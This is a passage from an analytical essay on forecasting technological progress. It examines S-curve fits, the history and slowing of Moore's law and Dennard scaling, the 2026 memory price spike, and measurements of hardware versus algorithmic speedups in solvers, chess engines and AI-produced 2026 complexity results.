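| No ceiling | none | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 1% | 1% | 24-fold | 91-fold |
| 5% | 5% | 13-fold | 20-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 6-fold | 8-fold |

In a typical year, transistor prices differed from what was expected by about 25%. With that much noise, nobody could detect a gap of 5%, and even 15% would be hard to see. Yet the 20-year forecasts in the first and third rows differ by a factor of about 50. METR objects to fitted S-curves for this reason, and more careful fitting can't solve the problem.

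An exponential and an S-curve can be hard to tell apart for decades. In Modis's example of US oil, both fit cumulative production about equally well from 1859 to 1951. They separated only after those 92 years, when cumulative production had reached around 20% of the S-curve's fitted ceiling.

His argument that exponentials must end is convincing for any physical quantity, but it doesn't show when they will end. Fitted ceilings can be far off. An S-curve that Modis fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off at roughly 9 billion, while another, fitted to estimates going back about 2,000 years, levels off at 1.75 trillion. He puts the uncertainty of the second figure at up to 75%, but even the low end of that range is almost 50 times the first figure. In 2012 he also wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but more than nine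 in ten Americans now use it.

He has also had successes. When many people feared that AIDS deaths would grow exponentially, he fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the actual share stopped rising near that level in about 1995. A ceiling is harder to estimate while a trend is still close to exponential than after growth has visibly slowed.

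Experts who relied on knowledge of the technology have also predicted too early an end to Moore's law. The Technium reports that IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that it would last ten more years, and predicted the same in 1988. Moore expected it to end when the smallest features on a chip reached 250 nanometres, a size the industry passed in 1997.

For a forecast a few years ahead, the choice between an exponential and an S-curve usually matters less than the accumulated random variation in growth. Over 20 years, the choice can matter more than everything else in the calculation. The forecast range from a random-walk model is then too narrow at the slow end unless the forecaster adds a separate probability that growth levels off. The forecaster has to base that probability on what limits the technology, because it can't be estimated from the early part of the curve.

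## Why chip progress held to a trend, and where it slowed

To estimate when a trend might end, a forecaster needs to know what has kept it going. Moore's law may have held because chip makers planned to meet it, in which case it lasts only as long as they keep paying to do so. Or it may come from the physics of small devices, in which case it should hold until that physics changes, regardless of their plans. The record partly supports both explanations. Physics determined which properties of a chip could keep improving, and competition and spending largely determined how fast they improved.

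### How the trend became a target

Moore did not set out to give the industry a schedule, and he later said he doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. By the 1990s, though, companies were openly planning around the trend. The US industry drew up a roadmap of the chip technology it would need over the next 15 years, and the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* reports that hundreds of scientists and engineers worked on it. The roadmap later became international, and its 2001 edition had more than 800 contributors, according to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a lecture by the engineer who chaired the roadmap's design group.

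IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, by the historian Cyrus Mody, explains why competitors would cooperate to maintain the trend. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, light-sensitive coatings and etching processes, which separate organisations develop years before a factory uses them. These organisations can't fully see one another's work, so they need a common target. Another historian, David Brock, compares Moore's law to an act of Congress, because the leading firms in effect agreed to maintain it.

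Competition could keep chipmakers on pace even without a roadmap. Around 1980, most American makers of 64-kilobit memory chips ran late because they were trying out techniques meant for the next generation. A few years earlier, such delays would probably have held up the whole generation. But Japanese firms had simply upgraded their 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years ahead of the Americans. By 1983 they held about three-quarters of world DRAM sales. The cost of a memory chip falls quickly as production grows, so latecomers had to match prices they couldn't yet afford.

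Managers have also deliberately changed the rate of progress. The Technium quotes Moore as saying that chip makers realised a new production process arrived every three years, and moved to every two years to get ahead of competitors. "We changed the slope," he said. IBM had raised the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year since 1956, a comfortable pace while it owned the patents. When makers of smaller disks began to improve faster, IBM ordered increases of 60% a year from 1990. By the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year, which cut the doubling time from about three years to less than one.

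But the industry moved faster than its published roadmap. Each generation of chips has lines about 0.7 times as wide as the last, which halves the area of a transistor. Kahng shows that the 1994 roadmap allowed three years per generation and the industry took two. In January 2002 Semiconductor Digest reported that chip makers had reached 130-nanometre lines a year ahead of the 1999 roadmap. If the roadmap had been purely a self-fulfilling prophecy, chip makers would have kept to its schedule. Companies seem to have assumed their competitors would keep to it, and tried to beat it.

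### Tuomi's and Kelly's objections

Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry at all, partly because there was no steady doubling to follow. That is true of Intel's average processor but not of its leading ones. The argument also rests on supply and demand. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, then at Fairchild, promised to sell chips far below what they cost to make, because he expected costs to fall quickly. This became normal practice, and the industry kept producing more computing power than its existing customers needed. New products then used the surplus, including calculators, the IBM PC and later the internet. In this account, rapid progress depended on a series of inventions that chip makers did not control.

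This explains where the money came from, which a roadmap cannot do. It doesn't rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy, though, because Tuomi's explanation includes expectations about the trend. A company that sells below cost is betting that the trend will continue, and Tuomi describes an industry "falling forward" in the hope that Moore's law would hold.

Kelly argues in The Technium that the trend has a deeper cause than anyone's plan. He thinks economics sets the rate, but the steady exponential improvement comes from the technology, because electronic devices get faster and cheaper as they shrink. His best evidence is that some trends began before anyone had noticed them. The density of magnetic storage, for example, was growing exponentially from 1956, nine years before Moore's article. Kelly also argued in 2009 that if belief were enough, solar panels would improve exponentially too, since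 investors would gladly believe in that. He was wrong about solar panels, whose prices had been falling exponentially for decades. But those prices fell far more slowly than chip prices, which still supports the weaker claim that belief can't make every technology improve at the same speed.

Cases where only one cause changed help to separate these explanations. When IBM changed its target and spending for disks, progress sped up within a few years, which suggests that the earlier rate had been a business decision. Clock speed in the 2000s was the opposite case, because the target stayed the same while the physics became less favourable. The amount of research needed to stay on the trend is also relevant, because Kelly imagines that even a Soviet-style world economy would have seen chips improve exponentially from "constant linear effort".

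### The growing research effort

The effort was far from constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They divided it by the average income of male American graduates, which gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They then defined

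research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip / number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a constant 35% a year (a logarithmic rate, equivalent to doubling every two years). On that assumption, research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. If growth slowed towards the end of the period, productivity fell even further.

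The result depends on which research counts:

| Research included | Increase, 1971–2014 |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Only the share that firms' patents suggest was about semiconductors | 8-fold |
| All research by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold |
| Intel only, patent-weighted | 347-fold |

The figure for Intel is misleading because the company was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research. Any company chosen for its later success will show enormous growth in its budget. Even the lowest estimate, however, is an eightfold increase.

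Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant percentage growth is an odd standard for judging researchers, because each doubling adds more transistors than the last. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. Even after accounting for the growth in the number of researchers, the transistors each one added to a chip per year rose about 165,000-fold. This is a fair objection to the claim that researchers became less productive. It matters less for forecasting, because a forecast that chips will keep doubling is a claim about percentage growth, and each percentage point now takes many more researchers.

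A line that plots transistor counts against time hides this growing input. A simple model shows how much could depend on it. Suppose that the growth rate g rises in proportion to the number of researchers S, but falls as the transistor count A gets higher:

g = c · S / A^β,

where c and β are constants. Because g stayed the same while S rose 18-fold, A^β must also have risen 18-fold. A rose about 3-million-fold, so

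β = ln 18 / ln 3,000,000 = 0.19.

If the number of researchers then stops growing, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β),

where g₀ is the initial growth rate of 0.35. After ten years the count has risen 14-fold instead of 32-fold. After 20 years it has risen about 80-fold instead of 1,024-fold, and the doubling time has lengthened from two years to almost five. With the lowest estimate of research growth, the 20-year gain is still only about 130-fold.

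The model assumes that difficulty depends on how far chips have already come, and different assumptions would give different numbers. But anyone who extends the historical trend by 20 years assumes, usually implicitly, that the industry will keep doubling its research effort about every ten years. That growth depends on chip sales, which is Tuomi's point about demand.

### Dennard scaling

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues published the rule behind this in 1974. A transistor uses most of its power when it switches, and that power is roughly

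P = C · V² · f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it has to move per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance falls by k, and the transistor can switch k times as often. The power per transistor becomes

(C/k) · (V/k)² · (k·f) = P/k².

Under Dennard scaling, a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by the same factor, k. Its power and area then both fall by a factor of k², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. With k = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds about twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and gives off no more heat.

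Engineers can pack smaller transistors onto a chip without making it run hotter only if the supply voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, and if engineers lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt that the threshold falls. In the early 2000s, as transistors shrank below 100 nanometres, the leakage became too large to ignore. Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, explained in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that engineers then had to lower the voltage more gradually.

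Under this formula, if the voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink and speed up as before, each one uses as much power as its larger predecessor. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation, or rises 1.4-fold if the clock speed also stays fixed. Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, which have stayed near 4 GHz (4 billion cycles per second) since about 2006. They used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, which speeds up a program only if its work can be divided between them.

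The problem did not surprise specialists. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a study of the roadmaps posted on an online forum, points out that Dennard's 1974 paper had already warned that leakage would not scale. But engineers could not know whether anyone would find a way round it. They did find a way round a related problem, current leaking through the thin insulating layer inside each transistor. Work on better insulators began in the mid-1990s, and Intel started selling chips with them in 2007.

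### The roadmap's forecast of clock speed

Clock speeds had been doubling with each generation of chips. Faster transistors contributed a factor of about 1.4, and the other 1.4 came from designs that did less work in each clock cycle, so that each cycle could be shorter. By 2001 designers had nearly exhausted the second method, and Kahng told his audience that the doubling could not continue. The 2001 roadmap therefore forecast slower growth, though still to almost 29 GHz by 2016.

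The 2007 edition reset the starting point to 4.7 GHz and cut the expected growth to about 8% a year. The table extends that rate to later years and compares both forecasts with rough figures for fast, commercially available processors.

| Year | 2001 roadmap | 2007 roadmap | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | | about 2 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz | about 4 GHz |
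| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 7.5 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.4 GHz | about 4 GHz |

The 2001 forecast of clock speed for 2016 was too high by a factor of about seven. An assumption that clock speed would stay at 1.7 GHz would have been too low by a factor of 2.4. From 2010 onwards, that assumption was more accurate than the combined judgement of 800 experts. Even the corrected forecast of 2007 was more than double the actual speed in 2016.

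The roadmap's good short-range results had shown no sign of this. The 1999 edition forecast clock speeds of 2.1 GHz for 2001, and Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported that processor makers were reaching that figure. Some outsiders were more cautious about the longer term. *Clock Rate versus IPC* (2000), by Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, argued that gains in clock speed would diminish, partly because the wires on a chip do not speed up as they shrink.

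It is debatable whether the roadmap was a forecast. The foreword to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) says that it "predicts" the industry's main trends over 15 years. Kahng, however, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the project, and the roadmap included many requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Industry insiders were asked for the forum study whether the clock figures had been failed predictions or ambitious targets. Dennard replied that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts" and that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game. Both readings are reasonable, but they have to apply to successes as well. If the roadmap's numbers were only targets, then meeting them is little evidence that anyone could predict progress.

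Some readers treated the roadmap's targets as data. Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a chart of processor clock speeds that runs to 2016. Its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, cites the roadmap's 2002 update for every year from 2001. More than a decade of the curve therefore consisted of targets that the industry went on to miss.

Clock speed is also the best evidence of how far a prophecy can be self-fulfilling. The same companies, competing just as hard, had published targets for both transistor size and clock speed. Transistor counts on leading processors kept doubling about every two years until at least 2010, but clock speed stopped rising around 2006 because of the limit on heat, despite the shared target. Kelly was right that the technology has to allow the improvement, but research spending grew, so the improvement did not come from constant effort.

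### Transistor counts and costs

Growth in transistor counts has since slowed too, at least for ordinary processors (CPUs). In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plotted the number of transistors on CPUs from 1975 to 2025, using a new database built with colleagues at MIT. Koomey compared each year's geometric mean with a line that doubles every two years and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

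Koomey's data track the typical processor rather than the most complex one, so they are closer to Tuomi's test than to Moore's own claim. Doubling the Pentium 4's transistor count every two years from 2000 gives 86 billion for 2022, and Nvidia's H100 of that year has 80 billion, so the largest chips were still close to that trend. An average can also slow for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. In 2015 Mack wrote that factories could already put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip economically, but that few products came near that number because designers could not make use of them. Koomey's data are therefore good evidence that the usual statement about processors no longer holds, but weaker evidence that factories have reached a limit.

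Cost is the better measure of chip progress, since Moore's original argument was about the cheapest way to make a component. For decades the cost of making a square centimetre of finished chip stayed about the same, so halving the area of a transistor also halved its cost. Mack attributes the steady cost per square centimetre to fewer defects, larger wafers and faster machines. Printing machines cost 100 times as much in 2015 as in 1980, but they also worked 100 times as fast.

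In the decade before 2015 this balance broke down. Printing very fine lines became so difficult that the cost per unit of area rose by about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year. The cost of a transistor was therefore changing by a factor of

1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825

each year, a fall of 17.5%. At that rate it halves every 3.6 years, compared with 2.4 years if the cost per area had stayed constant. If area costs keep rising by 10% a year, transistors stop getting cheaper once their area shrinks by less than 9% a year. Mack thought that 2015 might turn out to be the year when costs began to rise. Outsiders can't easily check this, because chip makers keep their production costs confidential.

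The price-performance of AI chips has kept rising, partly because better designs and shorter number formats can provide more operations per dollar even if transistors hardly get cheaper. But these gains have different limits than shrinking transistors does, so the history of Moore's law is a poor guide to how long they will last.

### The rise in memory prices in 2026

Memory has become much more expensive over the past year. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge* (2026). Someone looking only at prices might conclude that decades of progress had reversed.

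The cause was demand from cloud companies, which were expanding their data centres to run AI models. According to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), they began to buy ordinary server memory as well as the special kinds used with AI chips. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 the industry's revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4%, and the three largest makers reported record profits.

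A technical setback would instead show up as fewer bits per square millimetre or a higher cost of production, and it would reduce the makers' profits unless they could pass the cost on. Prices and technology have diverged before, though less dramatically. Tuomi cites an index in which memory prices fell by 41% a year in the late 1970s but by only about 19% a year between 1986 and 1996. Over roughly the same two decades, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months.

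The size of the jump is a problem for forecasts based on past prices. For DRAM, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38. On the same logarithmic scale, the rise from $8.70 to $48 is an increase of 1.7, whereas the trend implied a fall of about 0.4. The surprise was therefore 2.1, more than five times the typical size, although their figures are yearly averages, which vary less than prices in single months. If surprises follow a bell curve, such a year should almost never happen.

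The forecast from here depends on whether the rise is permanent. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the rise is permanent, and the chip would take almost four years to get back to $8.70 at the historical rate of decline. A fixed trend line, to which prices eventually return, may suit a shortage better, because high profits give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, though that will take time. SMM's *AI Server Growth Demand Supports Q4 Memory Contract Price Uptrend* (2026) reports a forecast of a further 10 to 15% rise in the last quarter of 2026, as makers keep moving their most advanced capacity to server memory, and suppliers expect supply to stay tight into 2028. Until the shortage eases, a price series for whole computers will show it as lost progress, although the memory chips are no worse than before.

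## Measuring software on fixed tasks

The cleanest way to separate software gains from hardware gains is to run old and new programs on both old and new machines, using the same problems. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* with SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true or prove that there is none. They ran solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a Pentium III computer from 1999, and solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

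The table shows how many formulas at least one of the three solvers in each group could solve:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

New hardware alone and new software alone each raised the total number of formulas solved from 87 to 124. Software did slightly better when the solvers are compared individually, since the new solvers each solved 77 to 106 formulas on the old computer and the old solvers each solved 71 to 93 on the new computer.

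New solvers on the new computer solved 111 more formulas than old solvers on the old one. Hardware alone accounts for 37 of these, software alone accounts for another 37, and the remaining 37 needed both. Any rule for dividing those last 37 between hardware and software is arbitrary.

The result also depends on which old solvers take part. The 1996 solver Grasp solved 73 formulas on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, while the 2003 solver siege went from 37 to 93. Fichte and colleagues also tried satz, a 1998 solver they left out of the contest. It solved 7 formulas on the old computer and 9 on the new one, so a team of solvers like it would have lost badly to modern software.

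The rules limited the new hardware somewhat. Each solver could use only one processor core and 512 MB of memory, although the 2019 server had several cores and 128 GB. Fichte and colleagues chose the formulas after trial runs. They rejected one older set because a modern solver could solve almost all of it easily, and recent competition formulas because many were too large for the old computer. These choices were sensible, but they favoured formulas that both teams had a chance of solving.

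### Dividing a speed-up between hardware and software

With running times instead of counts, the gains multiply. If T(s, h) is the time that software s needs on hardware h, then

T(old, old) / T(new, new) = [T(old, old) / T(old, new)] × [T(old, new) / T(new, new)].

The first bracket is the hardware gain, measured with the old program, and the second is the software gain, measured on the new machine. If an analyst changed the software first instead, the total would be the same, but the split would differ unless both programs gained equally from the new machine.

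Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured hardware and software gains separately for optimisation software. A linear program asks, for example, how much of each product a factory should make to minimise cost within given limits. In an integer program, some of the quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. They ran one old solver on a Pentium III and on a recent Core i7, and found the newer machine about 20 times faster. When they compared old and new solvers on the i7, the new ones were about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on integer programs. The combined gains from hardware and software were therefore about 180-fold for linear programs and 1,000-fold for integer programs.

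Because hardware and software speedups multiply, calculating software's share requires logarithms. That share is log 50 / log 1,000, or 57%, for integer programs and log 9 / log 180, or 42%, for linear ones. The shares differ even though the machines and the two decades are the same.

Speedups on individual problems vary far more. Hardware and software together made one integer program 57 times faster to solve. The solution time for another fell from 32 hours to under three seconds, a speedup of almost 44,000 times. The old solver split this second problem into 28,354 smaller ones, while the new solver didn't need to split it.

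The factor of 50 also covers only problems that the old solvers could finish. Of the 240 problems in the newest collection that Koch and colleagues used, 149 defeated every old solver for a full day, even on the i7. The new solvers typically needed 104 seconds for these. Nobody knows how long the old ones would have taken, so the average speed-up depends on what the analyst assumes:

| Time limit | Unsolved problems count as the limit | Unsolved problems count as ten times the limit |
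| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 37-fold | 226-fold |
| 24 hours | 335-fold | 1,647-fold |

Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50-fold gain separately from the 149 newly solvable problems. Faster hardware would probably have solved few of those 149, because the old solvers finished only 14 more problems in the whole test when given 24 hours instead of two. They also concede that developers had tuned the new solvers on these public collections, which may exaggerate the gain.

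### The 43,000-fold gain

The best-known comparison of software and hardware comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It stated that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. The report attributed a factor of about 1,000 of this speedup to hardware and 43,000 to algorithms.

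The 43,000 figure comes from one linear program with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, described the test in a talk, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017). In November 2002 he started the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to solve the program. On the same machine, the 1997 version took an hour and a half and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making the 2003 version about 43,500 times faster than the first.

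The software gain was therefore measured on fixed hardware. The 82-year figure was evidently calculated, since 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is just under 82 years. A typical computer of 1988 could not have held such a large problem in memory.

A problem this large also shows unusually large gains from algorithms. Across many linear programs, Bixby found that algorithms became about 3,300 times faster on average between 1988 and 2004, a thirteenth of the famous figure, while machines became about 1,600 times faster. The gain from algorithms was still larger than the gain from hardware, but by a factor of two instead of 43.

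The 43,500-fold gain, a doubling about every year for 15 years, would have been a very poor basis for a forecast. Progress almost stopped in the next decade and a half, and Bixby said in 2017 that algorithms for linear programs had hardly improved since 2004. The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured over about 20 years is a doubling every six years.

Reported speedups are even larger for integer programming. Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, showed a chart from Gurobi in which solvers became 6.4 million times faster between 1991 and 2023, not counting hardware. The first part of the chart, which covers CPLEX up to version 11 (2007), shows a 29,530-fold speedup. Bixby calculated this figure by comparing each version with the next and multiplying the results. Each comparison used only problems that at least one of the two versions could solve, so later comparisons included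 harder problems.

Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of these CPLEX versions directly, on almost the same set of problems, and found an average gain of only 68-fold. This is too low, because the 1991 version solved just 15% of the problems within the time limit of a little over eight hours, and the comparison leaves out how much longer the others would have taken. The chained figure avoids most of this error, but it doesn't describe the speed-up on any fixed set of problems. The true average gain is probably between 68-fold and 29,530-fold, which is too wide a range to be much use.

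The choice can decide whether software or hardware appears to have improved more. Bixby said that 2017 software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 machine. He put the software gain at 1.3 million, so he must have assumed that hardware became about 4,300 times faster. Combining Lodi's figure for the years to 2007 with Bixby's 43-fold gain since then gives a software gain of about 2,900, which would be slightly smaller than the hardware gain.

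### Chess ratings as a measure of speed

New software can make old hardware much better at chess. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a post on an online forum, describes a test of Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, with its computing power cut to that of a 1997 desktop computer. Its Elo rating fell from about 3,400 to about 3,000. A lead of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Even at 3,000, Stockfish 8 was stronger than Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. The post estimates that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop, and that better software could have made up for having 100 to 1,000 times less computing power.

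Tests of old software on new hardware are harder to find. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that a search of a large rating list found no old program running on a modern machine. The list's organisers had changed computers several times, and its entry for Fritz 5.32, a program from 1997, came from a Pentium 90. Such rating lists therefore mix hardware and software progress.

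Ratings also don't convert neatly into speed. According to *PAWN* (2026), the first version of Stockfish has an estimated rating of 2,747 and Stockfish 18 has 3,692. To express that gap of 945 points as a speed-up, an analyst needs to know how many points a tenfold increase in computing power is worth:

| Source of the conversion | Points per tenfold increase | Speed-up equal to 945 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
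| Tests of Stockfish | 329 | 740-fold |
| Chess programs from 1957 to 2019 | 242 | 8,000-fold |
| Deep Blue's designers | 200 | 53,000-fold |

The first row uses a formula from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and the other two use figures from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). The first is the most relevant because it comes from Stockfish, but the figure of 740 depends on both ratings being on the same scale.

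*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* also found that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in the ratings of chess programs since 1957. Programmers were also improving their software over those decades, so this figure, which comes from a regression on computing power alone, includes much of the effect of better software.

### A survey of 113 algorithm problems

Optimisation and chess are famous examples of software progress partly because they improved so much. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked for a more representative sample. They took 113 problems treated as important in 57 textbooks, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network, and traced the algorithms for each through more than 1,137 research papers.

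They didn't run any programs. They compared how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n, in the worst case. The following example shows why the growth rate matters. Suppose that an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 50 · n · log₂ n, where the factor of 50 stands for extra work at each stage. On a computer that carries out a billion steps per second:

| Input size n | Old method | New method | Gain |
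| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1.7 microseconds | 17 times slower |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 0.5 milliseconds | 2-fold |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 1 second | 1,000-fold |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 25 minutes | 670,000-fold |

No single number can describe how much better the new method is, because the improvement depends on the length of the list. The method is worse for lists shorter than about 440 items, but it turns an impossible task into a short wait for a list of a billion.

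Sherry and Thompson found the same dependence across their sample:

| Input size n | Problems that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

About half the problems had barely improved at any of these sizes. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a new method reduced the growth in the number of steps from exponential in the input size to a power of it. The often quoted result that 30 to 43% of algorithms kept pace with Moore's law applies to inputs of a million to a billion items. The median problem improved faster than hardware only for inputs of more than about a trillion items.

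The yearly rates make progress look steadier than it was. One example is the problem of finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the first method took about n³ steps. By 1982, after three improvements, the best took about n, and nobody can do better because a program has to read every number at least once. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold gain in five years and none since. The average from 1977 to 2021 is still 87% a year.

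Hardware trends look smoother than software trends, but part of the difference comes from averaging. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that integer programming solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, and attributes some of this regularity to combining many problems of varying difficulty in one measure. Even that series has a jump in 1998, when CPLEX became about ten times faster in one release because its developers built in decades of published theory that commercial solvers had ignored. The chess engine Stockfish had a similar jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

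### Accepting an approximate answer

Sherry and Thompson counted only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, but users can often save a lot of time by accepting a slightly worse one. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* that computing the shortest possible tour of one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. Grötschel cites an approximate tour of 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one.

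Li and colleagues extended the earlier survey to approximate methods for 118 problems and found that only about a fifth had benefited from them. The gains were mostly either negligible or enormous. Between a quarter and a third of the problems that take exponential time to solve exactly have an approximate method that takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows as a fixed power of n.

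Approximation also makes progress harder to measure because the task is no longer quite the same. If a delivery company doesn't mind a route that is 0.05% too long, the approximate method is a true speed-up for it, but the method doesn't help a mathematician who needs the shortest tour. On large inputs, about 15% of the approximate algorithms can give answers that are off by more than ten units or by more than a factor of ten, depending on how the error is defined.

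### The results of autumn 2026

Two results from the autumn of 2026 changed what computer scientists thought possible. The first concerns 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem that SAT solvers work on. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some positive constant c. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted this with a proof that a computer checked step by step, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). For any positive c, however small, Anthropic's algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

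The second result concerns multiplying two N-by-N matrices, or square tables of numbers, which takes about N³ steps by the school method. By 1990 researchers had reduced the exponent to 2.376, and over the next 35 years they lowered it by only about 0.005. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which OpenAI published in October 2026 and outside researchers have since proved again. It also describes an AI-generated proof, which OpenAI released in November, that no method can have a lower exponent. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

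A forecaster who extended the trend since 1990 would have expected almost no change in 2026. Extending the latest drop now would also give a wrong forecast, because the exponent can't fall any further. Past data showed no sign of either the jump or the end of progress.

The refutation also removes support from some claims that an algorithm is optimal. Li and colleagues cite research that found optimal algorithms for about half the problems in its sample. Claims of optimality that have a complete proof are unaffected. For example, sorting n items by comparing pairs needs about n log n steps, regardless of how fast 3-SAT can be solved.

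Other verdicts assumed the hypothesis or its stronger version, which fell with it, as Fortnow explained. They fall into two groups:

- For some problems, a faster algorithm now follows. In 2001 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane proved that a method this fast for 3-SAT would give similar methods for several other problems. One is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The belief that these problems need fully exponential time was therefore wrong.

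- For other problems the limit is now merely unproven. An example is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. The standard method takes about n² steps, and in 2015 Backurs and Indyk showed that a substantially faster one would refute the strong hypothesis. Since that hypothesis is false anyway, their argument no longer rules out a faster method, but it doesn't provide one either. Researchers can still defend the n² limit with other assumptions.

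Neither result necessarily makes any program faster. The modern SAT solvers in the time leap experiment take exponential time in the worst case, but they solved up to 195 of 200 formulas within 15 minutes each because formulas from practical uses have structure that the solvers exploit. An algorithm with a better worst case for very large n may not solve such formulas any faster.

Matrix multiplication has a longer record of theoretical improvements without practical use. At N = 10,000, going from N³ to N^2.37 steps would in theory give a gain of about 330-fold. Yet Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the 1990 algorithm or its successors, because each needs a constant number of extra steps far larger than the 50 in the example above. Lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 adds only another threefold gain at that size, and the exponent alone doesn't show whether the new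 method's constant is small enough to make it useful. Training an AI model consists largely of matrix multiplication, so a practical version would matter a great deal.

Sherry and Thompson checked whether such constants distort their survey. For the 65% of problems where they could count every step, the constants made almost no difference on average. Matrix multiplication seems to be an exception, and they note that the most complicated algorithms are the hardest to check.

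### The cost of writing programs

Software can also progress by becoming cheaper to write. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued that no single technique would bring a tenfold gain in productivity within a decade. He divided programming into essential work, which is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together, and accidental work, such as expressing those decisions in a programming language. If a tool makes a share p of the work free, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

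1 / (1 − p).

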